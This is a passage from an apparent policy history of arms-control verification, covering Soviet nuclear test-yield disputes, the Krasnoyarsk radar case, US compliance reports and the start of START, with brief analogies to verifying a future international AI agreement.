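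Evernden and Marsh also checked the correction against what was known of Soviet weapons. The CIA estimated that several new Soviet missiles carried warheads of 300 to 600 kilotons. For five large tests before 1976 at another site, Novaya Zemlya, a correction of 0.2 gave estimated yields of 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known Soviet warhead. A correction of 0.35 gave 400 to 500 kilotons. This argument is weaker than the seismic one because it assumes that the Soviets tested those warheads at full yield.

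Even the dissenters' figures did not prove perfect compliance. Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for the five largest recent tests. They expected seismological details to explain the excess, and saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 rather than 150. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and his colleagues used a correction of 0.35 and a separate set of calculations to get an average of 150 kilotons for the six largest.

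Government officials with access to the secret evidence also disagreed about what it meant. In *Presidential Report to the Congress*, David Hafemeister recalls that US agencies split three to three in 1987. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not think a violation probable; the arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defence secretary's office did. Reagan broke the tie by siding with the second group. Hafemeister, who was on the losing side as the State Department's technical lead on the issue, believes the process was politicised to relieve the pressure on Washington to accept the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban.

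### How much error to allow

The most thorough public review was *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had estimated yields above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many had estimates above the limit. If a country often tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of the estimates for those tests will be slightly higher by chance. The agency concluded that the Soviet pattern was consistent with compliance.

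It compared the problem to enforcing a speed limit. A reading of 160 kilotons was like 58.7 miles an hour in a 55 zone, for which the police do not write tickets. Concluding that a violation was likely would require an estimate of about 180 to 190 kilotons.

In early 1987, Defence Department officials told senators that seismic estimates were uncertain by a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this misleading, because with that uncertainty a 300-kiloton explosion had less than a 1 in 40 chance of registering at 150 or less. The chance of this happening three times in a row was about 1 in 64,000. A country trying to cheat also could not know in advance which way the random error would go, and its 300-kiloton test might look like 450.

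Those odds do not apply to systematic errors, such as a wrong correction for geology, which shift every estimate in the same direction. A government that knew its rival was underestimating the size of its tests could exploit such an error. But the small bias in the official estimates made Soviet tests look larger than they were, so it exposed the Soviets to a false accusation and did not help them hide violations.

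The standard for verification had also become stricter. In 1974 American officials had considered a factor-of-two uncertainty good enough to verify the treaty. By 1987 the Reagan administration wanted a factor of 1.3, the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX, a method it was promoting. The Office of Technology Assessment objected that the tolerable error should depend on the danger of a violation, not on what a favoured instrument can do.

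### Measuring the same explosion together

The original treaty included a partial remedy, which required each side, on ratification, to hand over geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions from each distinct testing area. But the Senate withheld its consent, partly because it doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough. Without ratification, the Soviets did not have to supply the data that might have reduced that doubt. Many experts also questioned the value of the data, because the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the other declared.

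CORRTEX offered such a check. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb. As the shock wave spreads through the rock, it crushes the cable and shorts it out, and equipment at the surface records how quickly the intact length shrinks. The faster the shock wave expands, the larger the explosion. The distance between the cable and the bomb must be measured accurately, because an error of one metre changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons for explosions near the 150-kiloton limit. The method also requires foreign staff at the test site.

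The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX at every test above 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment preferred to use it on a few explosions and so calibrate the Soviet site. Seismometers could then measure yields with the same accuracy, a factor of 1.3, without foreigners attending each test.

In 1987 both governments sent senior specialists from their weapons laboratories to Geneva to help the diplomats, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* recounts. The specialists designed two tests that both countries would measure on site. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. In a statement held by the Reagan Library (1988), the White House said that the experiments had shown CORRTEX was effective and unintrusive, and that they should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use.

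The governments kept the results secret, but *The New York Times* reported that the American team had measured the Soviet explosion at 115 kilotons and the Soviet team at 122. Each side also gave the other the yields of five earlier tests. Sykes (1991) describes a further check in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*. He used explosions elsewhere, corrected for geology, to fit a line relating magnitude to yield for the main testing area at Semipalatinsk. Soviet scientists had published the yields of some older tests, and these fell very close to the line. Including them barely changed the fit, which became magnitude = 4.48 + 0.79 × log₁₀(yield). He also found that the correction varied across the testing area, so even one site needed more than one calibration.

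A magnitude of 6.2, the level that had aroused suspicion, corresponds to 150 kilotons on Sykes's line and about 187 on Adushkin's. The lines use somewhat different sets of magnitudes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that calibration removed the case that large violations had occurred and left some doubt about small ones.

### The 1990 protocol and its commission

On 1 June 1990 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed new protocols to both treaties. Each side had to specify the boundaries and geology of its test sites. The other side could inspect the site of any weapons test planned above 35 kilotons, and could measure the yield of any planned above 50 kilotons with CORRTEX-type equipment or with seismometers inside the country.

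The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) explains why these triggers were far below the limit. A country can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Before the protocol, a country cheating this way had to make an illegal test look like one of 150 kilotons, but under the protocol the test would have to look like one of about 35 kilotons, or inspectors would arrive and find the cavity. The committee estimated that such a cavity for a 300-kiloton test would take years to dig and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

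The protocol also created a Bilateral Consultative Commission. The 1974 treaty had no such body and left questions to consultations between the governments. The new commission could change the protocol's technical provisions, including the data each side supplied and the equipment inspectors could use. That flexibility was useful because measurement methods improve, but the senators wanted changes to the essential provisions to go back to the Senate as amendments, so that the commission could not weaken verification by itself.

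A commission alone would probably not have settled the earlier dispute. Without a direct measurement of a Soviet explosion, the two delegations could have argued about the bias for years, as the American agencies did among themselves. A commission might have arranged the joint experiment sooner, but only if both governments had wanted it.

In 1990 Bush withdrew the charge that the Soviets had likely violated the limit, and the treaties entered into force on 11 December. The Senate committee had ruled out any major violation. It could not tell whether the Soviets had complied fully or had exceeded the limit slightly a few times, and it doubted that such small excesses would have served any military purpose.

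## 1983–1989: the Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 an American satellite first photographed the huge radar near Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet Union had been building it for several years, but cloud and the long northern nights had delayed its discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The United States raised the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission that year and included it in the public compliance report of 1984. Both governments agreed on the radar's location and the direction it faced, but took six years to settle the case.

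### Why early-warning radars had to stand at the border

The ABM Treaty's negotiators worried that one side might prepare a nationwide missile defence and then deploy it suddenly. Large radars were the slowest part of such a defence to build. According to the American *Memorandum of Conversation*, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, told the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in September 1988 that a ban on such radars in a country's interior gave each side years of notice, because it could see them coming.

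Both countries also wanted radars to warn them of an attack, so Article VI(b) allowed new ones on the periphery, facing outward. A radar there could detect approaching warheads but could not follow them across the country or guide interceptors towards them.

An agreed statement added a limit on phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can track many objects at once. Their average power in watts, multiplied by the antenna's area in square metres, could not exceed three million, so a radar with a 1,000-square-metre antenna could emit an average of at most 3,000 watts. The text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), exempted radars at permitted ABM sites and test ranges, early-warning radars at the border, and radars for tracking objects in space or verifying treaties.

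The Krasnoyarsk radar stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across some 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. These figures come from *National Security Decision Directive 313* (in Foreign Relations of the United States), which contains Reagan's instructions for a 1988 review of the treaty.

The Soviets had chosen the site to save money. *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), by the analyst Michael Krepon, draws on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts. They recalled that a legal site such as Noril'sk, in the far north, would have meant building in brutal weather without existing infrastructure. The defence minister and the General Staff preferred Krasnoyarsk, and the government prepared a cover story. A secret 1986 CIA report also concluded that the radar filled a gap in the Soviet warning network and that its builders wanted to be near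 transport.

American officials warned publicly that the radar could direct interceptors over much of Soviet Asia. Robert Gates, a senior CIA official, was more cautious before Congress. He said that some analysts doubted the radar's value for missile defence because an enemy could probably destroy it, as Gordon (1986) reported in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*. Shultz objected to the radar regardless of how well it would work, because if the Soviets could keep one large radar in the interior under another name, they could build more, and the treaty would no longer give years of notice.

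### The claim that it tracked satellites

The Soviets replied that the radar would track satellites and spacecraft, which the agreed statement allowed. This moved the argument from the radar's location to its purpose.

The Americans answered that the antenna was badly placed for long-range observation of space. According to the 1988 instructions, it pointed towards the horizon, where attacking missiles would first appear. It could not follow Soviet spacecraft as they entered orbit or landed, and it would miss the first orbit of satellites launched from Vandenberg in California. Podvig and Woolf report that Soviet representatives eventually had to concede in the commission that the radar would be poor at tracking space objects.

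Soviet officials were franker among themselves. Vitaly Katayev, who worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal note that the radar contradicted Article VI(b) because its antenna faced inland (Katayev, 1986). His government admitted this almost three years later.

The exemption for space tracking had made the cover story possible. In 1972 the negotiators had not agreed how to distinguish space-tracking radars from other kinds. In *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, the American diplomat Edward Ifft (1988) urged Washington to negotiate criteria to keep the problem from recurring. An AI agreement that let large data centres serve customers but not train new models would face a similar difficulty unless it specified how to tell the two apart.

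### The commission in the Reagan years

Many of Reagan's officials distrusted the commission. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, called it "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" and added, "The problem is violations." The administration had delayed its first session, in 1981, while officials argued over whether to accuse the Soviets or question them, and they decided to question them. Bradsher (1981) reported in *Soviet Arms Control View Frustrates U.S. Officials* that the Soviets bluntly denied any violation but privately pointed to loopholes in the treaty. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that the administration heavily downplayed the commission throughout Reagan's first term.

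The Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) still met regularly and had a crowded agenda. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985) contains the options that American officials prepared for the 29th session, due to open on 9 October 1985. Reagan and his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, would resolve the officials' disagreements. A CIA official's covering memo described the government as "highly fractured" over its plans, as it had been for several years. The agencies disagreed about whether to raise seven of the issues at all.

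| Issue | In favour of raising it | Against | Main reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| A submarine missile that Reagan had judged a technical violation | Defense secretary's office | State, Joint Chiefs, arms control agency, CIA director, US commissioner | It could expose intelligence sources |
| Possible deployment of the banned SS-16 missile | Defense secretary's office | State, Joint Chiefs, arms control agency, commissioner | Analysts were still assessing new intelligence |
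| Biological weapons | Defense secretary's office, Joint Chiefs | State, arms control agency, commissioner | The Soviets had refused to accept the message, and State thought it outside the commission's mandate |
| How to count mobile missiles | State, commissioner | Defense secretary's office, Joint Chiefs, arms control agency | It belonged in the new arms talks |
| Production and range of the Backfire bomber | Defense secretary's office | State, Joint Chiefs, arms control agency, commissioner | The latest estimate was about 28 aircraft a year, below the promised limit of 30 |
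| Rapid reloading of ABM launchers | Defense secretary's office, Joint Chiefs | State, arms control agency, commissioner | The Soviets had not repeated it |
| Mobile missile bases at former missile sites | State, Defense secretary's office, Joint Chiefs, arms control agency | Commissioner | It could reveal American uncertainty |

The Defense secretary's office wanted to raise six of the seven issues, and the State Department wanted to raise two. The only issue the Defense office opposed raising, on mobile missiles, would have started a discussion about counting rules. The Soviets had also proposed an additional way to dismantle missile submarines. State wanted to use the proposal to obtain rules for bombers that might have forced the Soviets to scrap up to 30 aircraft they described as tankers. The Defense office and the Joint Chiefs objected that the new procedure would help the Soviets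 convert old submarines to other military uses. They also thought that finishing the SALT II procedures would signal that Washington meant to observe that treaty for years. Writing dismantling rules had been some of the commission's most useful work in the 1970s, but the American agencies could no longer agree whether to continue it.

The Soviets said that several American complaints were too vague to answer. When the Americans asked about a new air-defence missile, the Soviets replied that they did not know what the concern was based on. They also said that a "rapid" reload could mean an hour, a day or a year. The State Department and the US arms control agency did not want to discuss the word because the US government had not yet decided what it meant.

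All the agencies agreed to pursue Krasnoyarsk. At the previous session the Soviets had argued that nobody could find a violation before the radar began operating, and had called suspending or dismantling it "out of the question". Under the recommended instructions, the American delegation would repeat Reagan's finding, demand dismantling and avoid detailed technical discussion, including of space tracking. If the Soviets offered nothing significant, the delegation could drop the subject until the next session. The Americans had good technical arguments, but they probably feared that debating them would make a plain breach look ambiguous.

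The commission could still settle narrower questions. In June 1985 the two sides signed a common understanding that restricted the simultaneous use of air-defence and ABM equipment while strategic missiles or interceptors were in flight. By late September the Americans had noted no further instances, though they continued to detect two other kinds of simultaneous operation that the understanding did not cover.

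### Thule and Fylingdales

The most serious Soviet complaint concerned American early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. The United States had operated radars at both sites since before the treaty and was replacing them with large phased arrays. Viktor Karpov, a senior Soviet arms control official, pointed out that none of the five original radars had been a phased array. He said the new ones far exceeded the three-million limit, and the United States could have built them legally in Connecticut but not abroad.

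Washington replied that Article VI(b) restricted only what a party deployed "in the future". It argued that the treaty allowed the two sites, along with whatever early-warning equipment later stood there, so a new radar at an old site was modernisation, not deployment. The treaty has an article on modernisation, in the text reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, but it mentions only ABM systems and their components. The United States insisted that Thule and Fylingdales were not ABM radars, so it had to rely on the treaty having no provision on modernising early-warning radars.

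Podvig and Woolf think the Soviet complaint had some technical merit. In September 1988 Shevardnadze offered to drop it if Soviet experts could visit Thule and found no violation. Shultz refused, saying the experts would only see a radar being modernised. He was right that a visit could not settle what "deploy" meant.

### The visit and the offers

In September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov won permission to take three members of Congress, along with scientists and journalists, to the Krasnoyarsk site. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) recounts that the visitors took more than 1,000 photographs and that nobody tried to stop them. The members of Congress concluded that the radar's location and orientation broke the treaty, but that it would be of little use for directing a missile defence and of doubtful use for tracking objects in space. Their visit gave the public a technical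 assessment that the commission's private exchanges had not provided.

On 23 October Gorbachev told Shultz that he would halt construction for a year. Shultz answered that the United States would accept only dismantling. A month later six senior Soviet officials, including Shevardnadze, set out their next offers in a memo, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive). They first proposed to mothball Krasnoyarsk if the Americans did the same with Thule and Fylingdales. As a last resort they would dismantle Krasnoyarsk's equipment if both countries promised not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years. They suggested leaving the other American accusations to the commission.

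The United States rejected any trade. Its delegation went to the August 1988 treaty review with orders to avoid technical issues and warn that Washington might declare a "material breach", a violation serious enough to justify ending the treaty. The review failed, and Ifft reported that some American delegates were openly gleeful. A Soviet diplomat, Yuri Roslyakov, had told him that the radar was a "stupid mistake" by people who were now dead, but that Moscow could not accept a solution that humiliated Gorbachev.

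Gorbachev then proposed turning the site into an international space research centre, and the argument shifted to how much of the radar the Soviets would have to destroy. In *Briefing Memorandum*, Nitze and Timbie gave Shultz two tests. The site must have no early-warning capability left, and rebuilding a prohibited radar there must take as long as the negotiators had expected in 1972. The Soviets would therefore have to remove both antennas and their buildings, though they might be able to keep the power supply. Karpov offered to remove only the transmitting antenna. According to the *Memorandum for the Record* (1988), in Foreign Relations of the United States, he explained that the Soviet Union had spent perhaps a billion roubles on the facility and that many at home opposed any dismantling.

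Experts from both sides met in Geneva on 31 October. The Soviets listed features that they said made the radar unsuitable for early warning, such as its lack of protection against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. They estimated that converting it would take at least three years. The Americans were not persuaded, and Reagan left office in January 1989 without declaring a material breach.

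### Why Moscow gave way

In September 1989 Shevardnadze told the new secretary of state, James Baker, that Krasnoyarsk was an early-warning radar, that the Soviets had put it there for convenience and to save money, and that they would dismantle it. Gorbachev made the same promise, without conditions, in a letter to President Bush. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported that on 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet legislature that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an open violation. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman finds this dubious, since Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memo.

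The radar's position and the treaty's wording were the same in 1989 as in 1985, so neither can explain why the Soviets changed their minds. The best explanation is that they wanted START, the treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. American officials had reportedly warned them that the Senate was unlikely to approve START while the radar stood. When dismantling began in May 1990, officials from both countries described it as a way to remove an obstacle to START, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). But Gorbachev already wanted arms reductions in 1987, and he spent two more years seeking something in return for dismantling the radar, so the American refusal to offer concessions for correcting a violation probably mattered too.

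The clear siting rule helps explain why the Soviets had to concede and could not get a compromise. Even prominent American supporters of arms control, such as Paul Warnke and Robert McNamara, rejected the Soviet cover story. The United States conceded nothing on Thule and Fylingdales, where the wording was more open to argument. The comparison is imperfect because Moscow had largely stopped pressing the link between the two cases by 1988.

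Public pressure made it hard for any American administration to drop the case, but it also made an admission more humiliating for the Soviets. Shevardnadze complained to Shultz about American propaganda and said that the Soviets would have preferred confidential talks. They also had reason to doubt American motives, since the charge helped Reagan defend the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for a missile defence that the ABM Treaty would not have allowed him to deploy.

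The United States was able to raise the case in the commission soon after the discovery, and Podvig and Woolf say the talks there helped both sides understand exactly what the complaint was. The commission could not rule on the claim that the radar was for space tracking, because any finding needed Soviet consent, and the American delegation had little room to negotiate. By 1988 the United States was arguing that the treaty review made the commission's second session of the year unnecessary. At the Geneva experts' meeting that October, the American side opened by saying that the group was not an extension of the commission.

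## Since 1984: national compliance reports

The United States pressed its complaint about Krasnoyarsk in the commission and also in a national compliance report, a government's published judgment on whether other states are keeping their agreements. A government can issue this judgment without the accused state's consent, which a finding by the commission requires. American presidents have sent these reports to Congress since 1984, and the law now requires one every year.

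### The first report

In the 1970s the US government discussed its compliance complaints mostly in private, and critics of arms control wanted them made public. One of the best-organised groups was the Committee on the Present Danger, which Nitze helped to found in 1976. By the end of 1979, according to a count cited by Everard, its leading members had taken part in 479 broadcasts, press conferences, debates and speaking engagements, and it had distributed more than 200,000 pamphlets and reports. Many of its directors later joined the Reagan administration, but critics kept pressing the government. In August 1983 the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* complained that the administration had been "strangely silent" about new evidence of a Soviet breach of the ABM Treaty.

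In its arms control legislation for the 1984 fiscal year, Congress required a report on Soviet compliance. Reagan had already set up an interagency committee under his national security adviser to study the subject. He sent Congress the first report on 23 January 1984. Its fact sheet, held by the Reagan Library (1984), lists seven findings.

| Subject | Rule | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and toxin weapons | The bans of 1925 and 1972 | Repeated violations |
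| A military exercise in 1981 | A 1975 political commitment to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops | Violation |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | ABM Treaty rules on siting | "Almost certainly" a violation |
| Coded signals from missile tests | SALT II ban on impeding verification | Violation |
| SS-X-25 missile | SALT II limit of one new type of light ICBM | Probable violation |
| SS-16 missile | SALT II ban on deploying it | Probable violation |
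| Nuclear test yields | The 150-kiloton limit | Likely violation |

Three of the findings concerned SALT II, which the United States had decided in 1981 not to ratify. The United States could therefore allege that Soviet conduct after that date violated only a political commitment.

In the SS-X-25 finding, officials combined technical evidence with treaty interpretation. SALT II counted a missile as new if, for example, its length, diameter, launch weight or payload differed from an existing type's by more than 5%. The Soviets had already used their one permitted new type and argued that the SS-X-25 was not another. The Americans replied that if it was an old type with a single warhead, another rule required the warhead to make up at least half of the payload. In the one test for which they had data, it did not. They concluded that the missile broke a rule however the Soviets classified it.

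### What the grades mean

The fact sheet did not define "almost certain", "probable" or "likely", so a reader could not tell whether a "probable" violation was a stronger charge than a "likely" one. It called the SS-16 a probable violation and the nuclear tests a likely one, though it described the evidence on both as ambiguous.

The scale soon became more complicated. In early 1987 Reagan approved the findings for the next report in a secret directive, *National Security Decision Directive 260*, which the Office of the Historian has since published. It called Soviet work on movable ABM components a "potential violation" and the rapid reloading of launchers an "ambiguous situation". It said the evidence on the joint operation of air-defence and ABM equipment was insufficient for a full assessment, but that the Soviets had "probably" broken the rules. It then combined these findings with the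 radar to suggest that the Soviet Union might be preparing a nationwide missile defence. Several weak signs can reasonably support a suspicion that none would support alone, but they can also make the overall pattern look more certain than the individual findings, especially when the same analysts have resolved each doubt in the same direction.

The modern report uses two main grades, which the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) defines:

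- A **violation** is conduct that the United States has determined to be contrary to a state's obligations under a binding agreement.
- A **compliance concern** means that the United States has reason to believe a state may not have complied, but doubt about the facts or the law has prevented a determination.

For political commitments, the department instead uses the terms "non-adherence" and "adherence concerns". It makes no findings solely about possible future breaches. The definitions do not specify how certain officials must be before they call something a violation, so officials must use their judgement to choose between the two grades.

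In 2019 and 2020, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found particles of processed uranium at undeclared sites in Iran. In the 2024 edition of its compliance report, the U.S. State Department said that Iran's failure to cooperate fully with the investigation raised concerns, which had grown over time. In the 2025 edition, it called both this and Iran's failure to supply early design information for new nuclear facilities violations. Iran replied that it had declared all its nuclear material and had suspended the rule on design information, but the IAEA said Iran could not suspend that rule by itself.

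The department did not explain why it had raised the grade. It also did not have to prove what had happened at the two sites still in question, because Iran had a separate duty to cooperate with inspectors. An AI agreement could include a similar duty. A government that refused to explain what a data centre had been used to train would then be in breach, even if nobody could establish what that was.

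In 2025 the department used both grades under the biological weapons ban. It found Russia in violation, saying that Russia had absorbed the Soviet weapons programme instead of dismantling it and pointing to renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad. It raised only a compliance concern about Iran, because the department said it was difficult to separate some of Iran's permitted health and defensive work from prohibited research. It also raised a concern about China, partly over military research on marine toxins. The United States lacked the information to say whether China had eliminated a weapons programme that American analysts believe lasted until at least the late 1980s.

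### Who writes it, and what stays secret

The current law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress*, requires the president to submit the report by 15 April. The State Department drafts it from evidence that the intelligence agencies supply. The director of national intelligence must agree to the text, and the department must consult the defence and energy secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Until 1999 the arms control agency prepared the report, and it had to consult the director of central intelligence but did not need his agreement. The change strengthened the intelligence agencies against a department that might want to protect a negotiation.

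For each dispute, the department must describe the issue, its past and planned efforts to resolve it with the other state, any damage to American security, and possible remedies. The law does not give the accused state a hearing before publication. The department says it seeks to address concerns through diplomacy "whenever possible".

Congress has also made it harder for a president to hide a compliance problem. Since 1999, each yearly report has had to include any unresolved issue until the government explains in detail how it was settled. Under a 2015 amendment, if the president misses the April deadline, the director of national intelligence must send a separate assessment by 15 June. These rules partly address Senator Glenn's worry in 1979 that an administration would not want to report a violation soon after arguing for a treaty. The Senate can also demand more reporting on a particular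 treaty. According to the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), the Senate asked for a yearly certification that Russia was complying with New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

Some findings and much of the evidence may appear only in secret annexes. The 1987 directive ordered a secret report on every issue the officials had analysed and a public one limited to issues that Washington had already raised with Moscow. The secret versions sometimes leaked. In *Further Cheating by Soviets on Arms Control Uncovered* (*The Washington Times*, 1986), Gertz revealed that the classified report of December 1985 listed a tenth major violation beyond the nine that the White House had published.

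### The 1993 report

When the Senate approved START in 1992, it asked the president for a broader assessment that would list Soviet violations of five nuclear agreements, list the actions that complied with them, and compare the military significance of the two. Hafemeister, who worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee when it set this requirement, examined the executive branch's March 1993 report. The report had 11 pages on violations, 2.3 on compliance and 1.3 on the comparison.

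The pages on the INF Treaty are more useful as a record of how disputes ended. The Soviets carried missiles on their launchers in transit, which the treaty allowed only at repair or elimination facilities. They notified the United States of nearly 200 such journeys and changed the practice after talks in the treaty's Special Verification Commission. They also parked some missiles just outside two elimination sites, and the remedy was to redraw the sites' boundaries. For ten days in March 1990, they refused to let American inspectors X-ray missiles leaving a factory. The Americans changed the procedure the Soviets had objected to, and the Soviets accepted the new one.

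A more serious case concerned SS-23 missiles, a type the Soviet Union had promised to eliminate. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying some, and the United States learned that three Soviet allies had them. The Soviets said they had transferred the missiles before the treaty took effect. The United States concluded that the Soviets had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty's elimination rules. Hafemeister adds that the Americans had not asked about such transfers during the negotiations, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershing missiles they operated jointly with West Germany.

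Hafemeister judged the six lesser INF violations militarily insignificant and blamed them mostly on sloppiness. He complained mainly about the report's omissions. The Soviets had destroyed 1,846 missiles able to carry 3,154 warheads, but the report mentioned only that they had eliminated everything they had declared. It compared the treaty's benefits with the breaches in one sentence, which said that the treaty had on balance strengthened Western security. He had helped to design the assignment, so he had reason to be disappointed. Still, the page counts support him, and a legislator who read only the list of breaches would have got a poor idea of what the treaty had achieved.

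### Replies from Moscow and Beijing

The Soviet Union answered the reports with denials and accusations of its own. In June 1985 Reagan said he would keep observing SALT II if the Soviets showed restraint and corrected their violations. The Soviet government accused him of gradually "crawling" out of the treaty, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords* reported. That December, newspapers printed details of the new compliance report before Congress received it. The Soviet news agency Tass called the charges an "anti-Soviet song and dance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. ‘Song, Dance’*.

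Russia later listed its own complaints under the INF Treaty, about American target missiles, armed drones and missile-defence launchers. Podvig and Woolf note that it had raised the first two by 2000 or 2001, long before the United States accused it over the 9M729 missile, so those two complaints were not simply a response to that accusation.

The American reports include little evaluation of such complaints. The law requires them to cover the United States' own compliance, but the department that defends American conduct also writes the assessment. The 2025 edition found the United States in compliance with all its obligations in 2024, and its public chapter on the subject mentions no foreign complaint.

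China's sharpest recent reply was to a charge made outside the annual report. On 6 February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a secret nuclear test in 2020. He said China had muffled the explosion to hide it from seismometers, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* noted that the April 2025 compliance report had not mentioned such a test. An international monitoring group said it had detected no such event, according to Ynet's *US claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020* (2026). SpaceWar reported that China called the allegations "outright lies" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing. American officials released further details on 23 February.

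### Does publication help?

Supporters can argue that the reports work where a commission cannot. They cover treaties and promises that have no joint body, and they give legislators a regular account of whether other states keep their word. They also let a government penalize a state that refuses to admit anything. In *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance*, Bush (1991) credited the American demand for strict adherence with positive results. The Krasnoyarsk case supports this claim to some extent, though the Soviets also wanted START.

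The agreement can be damaged too. The 1987 directive gives the pattern of Soviet violations as Reagan's main reason for ending American observance of the SALT limits in May 1986. The Soviets asked for a special session of the Standing Consultative Commission, which met that July. The Americans promised not to deploy more missiles and bombers than the Soviet Union and proposed that both sides show restraint, but the Soviets rejected the idea. In November the United States exceeded a SALT II limit by deploying a bomber. Whatever pressure this put on Moscow, it also gave the Americans one less reason to insist that the Soviets keep to those limits.

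The reports also serve domestic politics. One aim of the public briefings in the 1987 directive was to "develop support for appropriate responses". In October 1984, four weeks before the presidential election, Reagan sent Congress a summary of an advisory committee's study of 25 years of Soviet conduct. In his covering letter (Reagan Library, 1984), he acknowledged that no government agency had formally reviewed the study's methods or conclusions. But Congress had demanded the study, so the timing was not entirely his choice. In 2020 the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* argued that the department was blaming others on little evidence while the administration abandoned American arms control commitments.

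Everard argues that public accusations of cheating made it harder for the commission to discuss the same cases usefully. If so, disputes should go better when the parties talk before making accusations public. Four cases allow a rough test of this prediction.

| Case | Private discussion | Publication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | In the commission from 1983 | January 1984 | Soviet admission in 1989 |
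| Nuclear test yields | Before the first report | January 1984 | Joint measurement in 1988; charge withdrawn in 1990 |
| INF missiles carried on launchers | In the Special Verification Commission | The 1993 report recorded the remedy | Soviets changed the practice |
| 9M729 missile | Diplomatic talks from 2013; first formal commission meeting in late 2016 | July 2014 | Treaty ended in 2019 |

The United States spoke to the other side before publishing in at least three of these cases, including the one that failed, so a prior conversation was not enough. In the Krasnoyarsk case both governments knew exactly what the complaint was about, whereas Washington did not publicly identify the Russian missile until late 2017. The comparison is also biased, because governments fix easy problems quietly and tend to publish the ones that private talks have failed to settle. Published disputes would therefore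 look harder to resolve even if publication did no harm.

Public accusations are also hard to retract, as the test-yield case shows. That accusation remained official policy for six years, although Hafemeister thinks the existing seismic evidence should have been enough to withdraw it. A president who has made a mistaken charge in public has to explain the mistake to Congress and the press, while a commissioner can drop a mistaken question at the next session with little embarrassment.

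### Using a report with a commission

The 1987 rule, under which the public report covered only issues already raised with Moscow, is a good starting point. The accusing government could go further and give the commission the specific facts it relies on, hear the answer, and publish a compliance concern only if the doubt remains. It could reserve the word "violation" for cases where it no longer seriously doubts the facts or the rule. An annual deadline would give the accused government a reason to answer and stop it from delaying the matter indefinitely in private.

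The secrecy of the 1970s showed that settlements also need publicity. A government can use its report to tell legislators that a practice has stopped, as happened in 1993 with the INF Treaty, and the parties can agree in advance which technical details to leave out.

For an AI agreement, this combination would be most useful when rival governments disagree about the size of a training run. The United States could publish its estimate without China's consent, but China could publish a lower one. If both kept their evidence secret, other countries would have little basis for choosing between the estimates. A commission could work out a common method of counting, much as the joint nuclear tests gave both sides a common measurement, but only if the two governments kept meeting. The State Department recorded no discussions with Russia or Iran in 2024 about its biological weapons findings against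 them, and it repeated both findings in April 2025.

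## 1991–2009: the START commission

Moscow had given up the Krasnoyarsk radar partly to get the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START, which Bush and Gorbachev signed on 31 July 1991. START required deep cuts, whereas SALT I had only frozen the number of launchers. Each side had seven years from the treaty's entry into force to reduce its deployed forces to no more than 1,600 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, with no more than 6,000 warheads. The treaty attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so a government could calculate the other side's missile warheads by counting its missiles.

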